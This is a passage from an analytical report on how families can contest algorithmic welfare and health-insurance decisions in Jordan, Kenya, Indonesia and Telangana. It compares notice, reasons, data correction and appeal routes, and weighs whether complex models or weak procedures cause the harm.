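Applicants could not check the formula either. NAF described the broad areas the indicators cover but declined to give the full list or the weights, saying these were for internal use and "constantly changing". Human Rights Watch showed the government's technical description to two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and neither could tell what kind of model it described. Applicants had to guess what counted against them. Five people believed that a car had, and some in Burbaita had put their cars in a neighbour's name. NAF replied that no single indicator excludes anyone, apart from the rules on newer cars and businesses, and that about a quarter of recipients own a car.

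NAF did stop using the formula to set the size of each payment after many people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. It now pays between 40 and 136 dinars a month, depending on family size and circumstances such as disability or old age. A single family's appeal would probably not have achieved this.

A family can also lose an appeal when the reason for its rejection is clear and its data are correct. NAF's formula counts only the Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally can't pass on their citizenship to their children, so a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children counts as a household of one. One such woman, Hiba, appealed and said a NAF employee told her she was ineligible because her children were not Jordanian. The employee had applied the rule correctly, so only a change in the rule could have helped her.

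NAF received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, which it attributed to tighter eligibility rules. It had 107 employees working on Takaful, so each would have had about 935 appeals even if they had all worked only on appeals. In a 2020 survey of applicants, 75 per cent did not know that they could complain about the registration process. Misha'al, whose payments had stopped, travelled about 90 minutes to the office that takes appeals, found dozens of people ahead of him and went home. Another applicant, Fatima, appealed online, and NAF confirmed its decision without explaining it.

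NAF said it responds to 98 per cent of complaints. Neither that figure nor the number of appeals shows how often a family got a different result. The World Bank defended Takaful as one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. It said in 2023 that it was helping NAF refine the formula and expected to publish an evaluation that July. Jordan adopted a data protection law later that year. Stronger rights over personal data could help the man with the transferred car, but not a family whose prediction is wrong despite accurate records.

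### Kenya: a formula that sets a bill

Kenya uses the same kind of formula to charge people for health insurance. Since October 2024 the Social Health Authority (SHA) has charged people without a formal salary a percentage of their predicted income. About 83 per cent of workers are in the informal economy. Under the previous system, informal workers who joined paid a flat 500 shillings a month.

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), a joint investigation with the Guardian and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a hypothetical couple with two children on a small farm. They earn 11,000 shillings, but the formula predicts 18,500, so their premium is about two-thirds higher than it should be. Owning their home adds 3,287 shillings to the prediction and having a phone adds 2,970, while an iron roof takes off 1,710. The form doesn't ask about their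 bad harvest, and all their answers are true, so they would have nothing to correct.

Some of the weights in the example look strange. A concrete floor lowers the predicted income by 2,338 shillings, and mud walls raise it by 126. Regressions often produce such weights when traits overlap, and the total isn't necessarily less accurate as a result. But a family that saw these weights would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

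The developers knew that the formula would overstate the incomes of the poor and understate those of the rich, because its estimates, like those of other proxy means tests, were pulled toward the mean. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, said they could classify poor households more accurately and undercharge more of the rich, or classify rich households more accurately and overcharge more of the poor. According to Khaoya, the government chose accuracy for the rich. He argued that a rich person whose bill was too low would never report it. In a shorter account of the investigation, Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues wrote that poor people whose bills were too high had a reason to complain.

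This made appeals part of the design, because the government was relying on the poorest households to find and correct its errors. The argument holds only if people can appeal easily and a reviewer can lower a premium even when the answers on the form are correct.

Consultants from the data firm IDinsight examined the system before the government launched it and called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey behind it had too few of the poorest households and too many middle-income ones, and it predated several economic shocks. The consultants recommended a way for people to contest unfair predictions. They also adjusted the model, and in late September 2024, days before the launch, they reported that predictions for low-income households had improved by 7 per cent. They would not guarantee that the model was better overall, and without current national data they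 could not say how accurate it was.

The government had published the formula in the official gazette in March 2024 without naming the indicators or their weights. In 2025 the reporters asked SHA for the details under the access to information law. They got a ten-page document only after complaining to the Ombudsman. It listed more than 40 indicators and explained how to turn the answers into numbers. The reporters used the document and the government's household survey to build their own version of the model. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

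The rebuilt model overstated the incomes of many poor households and understated those of many rich ones. The reporters added IDinsight's adjustments, but these did not make it more accurate. More than half of poor households would still have paid significantly too much, and some that should have paid the minimum of 300 shillings a month were billed 800 or more. IDinsight may have measured an improvement because it had collected its own survey data. The rebuilt model is also only as close to the real one as SHA's document allows. SHA told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original version.

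Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while she was pregnant. According to Lighthouse Reports, the automated appeal line refused her request without giving a reason. Khaoya's argument relied on appeals like hers. One case doesn't show how often appeals fail, and SHA has not addressed this in its public defence.

SHA says the system is fair and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). According to SHA, 45 per cent of informal households pay 300 to 500 shillings a month, 47 per cent pay 501 to 850, 7.1 per cent pay 1,001 to 3,499, and 0.4 per cent pay more than 3,500. SHA also said it would keep refining the formula as it collected more data.

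These shares don't show whether the right households are in each band. A family that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 800 counts among the 92 per cent who pay 850 or less. A formula that pulls predictions toward the average would also put most households in a narrow range of premiums, like the one in SHA's figures.

Kenyan health officials and aid workers had similar doubts. Maritim et al. (2026) interviewed 23 people involved in an earlier programme of free insurance for the poor. Interviewees worried that SHA's method would exclude people, be open to manipulation and fail to capture what communities mean by poverty. The study recommends that communities check who has been identified as poor, which would give a family that answered correctly another source of evidence for contesting its score.

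### Indonesia: a rank that moves when other families change

Indonesia has merged three databases of poor households into one national registry (DTSEN). The national statistics office (BPS) ranks every family in it by estimated standard of living and divides them into ten equal groups, or deciles. The government uses the deciles for cash transfers and university grants, and in 2026 it was considering them for fuel subsidies too. In August and September, many people complained that their decile was wrong.

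BPS estimates living standards from spending because it does not have income data for every family, a BPS deputy said in Metro TV's *BPS Ungkap Penyebab DTSEN Tidak Gunakan Pendapatan dan Perubahan Desil* (2026). The deputy said the ranking uses more than 30 variables, but days earlier BPS had put the number of indicators at ten, according to Republika's *BPS Luruskan Salah Kaprah soal Desil DTSEN* (2026). Both figures could be right if each indicator covers several variables, but a family trying to understand its rank would first have to work that out.

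*Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that in September BPS acknowledged an error rate of 23 per cent. The figure refers to the model that estimates household spending, so it is not the exclusion error, which is the share of poor families who miss out. If it is the typical gap between estimated and real spending, its effect on a family's decile depends on how close together the deciles are. For example, if neighbouring deciles near the middle differ by about a fifth, an overestimate of 23 per cent would put a family at least one decile too high, and the family could lose a benefit.

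It would take a much larger error to put a very poor family in the ninth decile, where Timbul, a pedicab driver near Yogyakarta, was once ranked. Wrong or mismatched data may be a likelier cause than the model's ordinary error. BPS sent staff to his home to check the data (Novalius 2026, *Respons Cepat BPS Tindak Lanjuti Data Timbul*). The registry covers the whole country, so home visits like this can help only a small share of families. Newspapers also found the opposite mistake. The Jakarta Post editorial *Faulty tool costs fortune* (2026) contrasts pedicab drivers whom the registry labelled wealthy with a millionaire lawmaker who qualified for aid.

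Families can ask for an update to their data, but BPS says that an update doesn't automatically change their decile. Pangastuti (2026), in *BPS Luruskan soal Desil DTSEN*, reports that BPS objected even to the word "correction" and preferred "update". This position makes statistical sense because a decile is a place in a ranking. A family that reports a lost job or a smaller house moves down only if its estimate falls below those of enough other families. A family can also move up when only other families' records have changed. A family therefore can't tell from its decile alone whether BPS has made a mistake about it or ignored its update.

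According to *BPS DIY Jelaskan Kenapa Desil DTSEN Bisa Berubah* (Umah 2026), the acting head of the Yogyakarta statistics office told reporters that a decile shows a family's relative position and is not a label for rich or poor. The office also said that the ranking depends heavily on accurate, current data from other agencies. But some programmes use the decile as a cut-off for eligibility. *'Desil-desilan'* (Nugroho 2026) criticises this use, arguing that officials are treating an uncertain estimate as an indisputable fact.

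A family also can't easily tell who can change its result. BPS calculates the rank, but the Ministry of Social Affairs explained in September how people could object to it, according to CNN Indonesia's *Cara Sanggah Data Desil yang Tak Sesuai, Bisakah Lewat WA?* (2026). BPS also said that a decile doesn't automatically entitle anyone to aid, because each programme applies its own criteria, according to Frida's *Masuk DTSEN Bukan Berarti Dapat Bansos, BPS Ungkap Penjelasan soal Desil* (2026). A family could persuade the ministry to update its data, remain in the same decile, and then learn that the programme had another reason to refuse it.

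A successful objection may help a student little if the corrected decile arrives after university registration has closed. *Anggota DPR Soroti Penataan Desil Imbas Ribuan Mahasiswa Tak Bisa Daftar Ulang* (Ilham, 2026) reports that thousands of students could not re-register in September because of problems with deciles. A parliamentary commission had already asked BPS to update the data within two weeks because mismatches were holding up aid, according to Harian Jogja's *Komisi X Soroti Data Desil, BPS Diminta Tuntaskan 2 Minggu* (2026).

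The government responded mainly by spending on data. It allocated 7 trillion rupiah, about $390 million, for BPS to improve the registry and carry out the 2026 economic census, according to Metro TV's *Pemerintah Gelontorkan Rp7 Triliun ke BPS untuk Perbaiki Data Desil* (2026). Maharda (2026) argued in the Jakarta Post column *Getting social assistance targeting right* that the complaints were a reason to refine the registry, not abandon it. Better data would help families like Timbul's if their records were wrong. Neither BPS nor the ministry appears to have published how many objections changed a decile or restored a benefit, including after the earlier removal of 1.9 million recipients from the aid list.

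### Telangana and the four cases compared

In the Indian state of Telangana, people lost food rations because records were wrongly matched, and no prediction of consumption was involved. The state's Samagra Vedika system links records about the same person across government databases. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that it had confused Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name, and the family lost its ration card. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-check cancelled cards. Of about 206,000 applications officials had processed, about 15,500 (7.5 per cent) came from families that were eligible after all.

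That share covers only people who applied for a re-check, so it isn't an error rate for the whole system. A wrong match is the easiest kind of error to prove, yet many of these cases were reviewed only after a court order.

| Part of contestability | Jordan | Kenya | Indonesia | Telangana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Text message or online notice, though some payments stopped unexpectedly | The premium appears when the household completes the form | Families can learn their decile, but it can change with each update | Often none before the card was cancelled |
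| Reason | "Not among the poorest" | None in the appeal that reporters followed | General explanations of how the ranking works | A record, such as a car, that might belong to someone else |
| Correcting data | Possible, but the limit on expenses encourages false answers | Households enter their own answers, which may be right when the prediction is wrong | Possible, but an update may not change the decile | Possible if the family can prove that the record is wrong |
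| Challenging the formula | NAF withheld the weights, but complaints ended their use in setting payments | Reporters got the details through the Ombudsman | Public and parliamentary pressure, with no clear route for one family | The dispute was about matched records |
| Review | About 100,000 appeals and 107 staff | An automated appeal line | Split between BPS, the ministry and each programme | Officials re-checked cases after a court order |

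None of the four governments appears to have published the most informative figure about its appeals, the share of rejected families that got a different result on appeal, broken down by cause. Without it, a government can't tell whether most successful appeals correct wrong records or wrong predictions. A low number of appeals wouldn't answer that question either, since many people in Jordan didn't know how to complain.

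### Complex models or weak procedures

More complex models could make scores harder to contest. An official using a short scorecard can tell a family that its car and concrete house put it over the limit. If the score comes from a model that combines hundreds of measurements, there may be no explanation that short, and the family can't recalculate the score by hand. Some communities already see the ordinary proxy means test as a black box, as the World Bank acknowledges in its 2022 book on targeting, cited by Human Rights Watch.

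In these four cases, however, complexity explains little of the harm. Reporters could list the amount Kenya's formula assigned to each answer, and SHA could have given every household the same breakdown. NAF could have told each applicant which indicators mattered most. In Telangana, the reason for the decision was simply a car. People could not contest these decisions because agencies withheld information, had too few staff, or gave nobody a clear duty to reconsider the case. Those failures do not depend on how complex the model is, so going back to a simpler formula would not fix them.

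Complexity matters more for outsiders who check a system. The Kenyan reporters could rebuild the model from a ten-page document and a survey that the statistics bureau would give them. If SHA had used phone records, the reporters would also have needed the private records of millions of people, and the Ombudsman could hardly have ordered the release of those records. A government can still let independent auditors test a model like that on confidential data, but journalists and rejected applicants would depend on the auditors.

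A more accurate model would also make wrong predictions for fewer families whose answers were correct. In the district with 200 poor households and 200 places, raising R² from 0.42 to 0.64 would cut the number of poor households missed from about 94 to about 70. Gaining a place helps those 24 families more than a clear explanation of their refusal would. The other 70 would still need to appeal, and their appeals may be harder to win if the new model is harder to explain.

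Keeping the model simple reduced accuracy only slightly for the four-question decision tree in the German unemployment study, but more in Bangladesh, where the ten-question scorecard reached clearly fewer of the poorest households than the full questionnaire did. A government can also use the more accurate model to make the first list and give rejected families a human review based on other evidence. That would keep most of the gain in accuracy, but only for as long as the government pays for the reviewers.

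### What a household could correct in a phone-based score

A household that phone records had ranked as too rich could correct a few things about how it was linked to those records. The number might belong to a relative who has moved out, or the SIM card might be in someone else's name. The household might have several numbers, with only one in the data, or no phone at all. Problems like these kept some households in the Bangladeshi test from getting a score, and a clerk could resolve many of them.

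The family usually could not have its call records corrected, because the operator had recorded the calls accurately. Suppose a woman lends her phone to neighbours who don't have one. Her phone then receives calls from many people, which the model may associate with wealth. As with the Kenyan farm, accurate data lead to a wrong conclusion, but here the woman might not realise that lending her phone raised her score.

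An explanation of her score would help her less than if the score came from a questionnaire. The Bangladeshi model combined more than a thousand features, each only weakly related to consumption, so a list of the top three or four reasons would leave out most of the calculation. Some reasons, such as the size of her credit purchases, would show her how to game the score but give her nothing to dispute.

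She might not be able to see the data either, since even the researchers in Bangladesh never saw the raw records. To check a score, a family would need its records from the operator, the instructions for turning them into features, and the model. Few people could use these without expert help.

A cheaper remedy is to let rejected households ask for an ordinary interview. GiveDirectly's programme in Bangladesh examined about 100,000 households and had places for about 21,000. If a quarter of the 79,000 rejected households asked for an interview at $4 each, the interviews would cost about $79,000, under 2 per cent of the $5 million budget. Families could see and correct their answers, and the questionnaire was much more accurate than phone records in that area. The programme would have to reserve some places for those who qualified, and publicise the interviews by some means other than phone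 to reach households without one. A formula would still score the answers, so a family with an ill father would also need a reviewer who could take the hospital bills into account.
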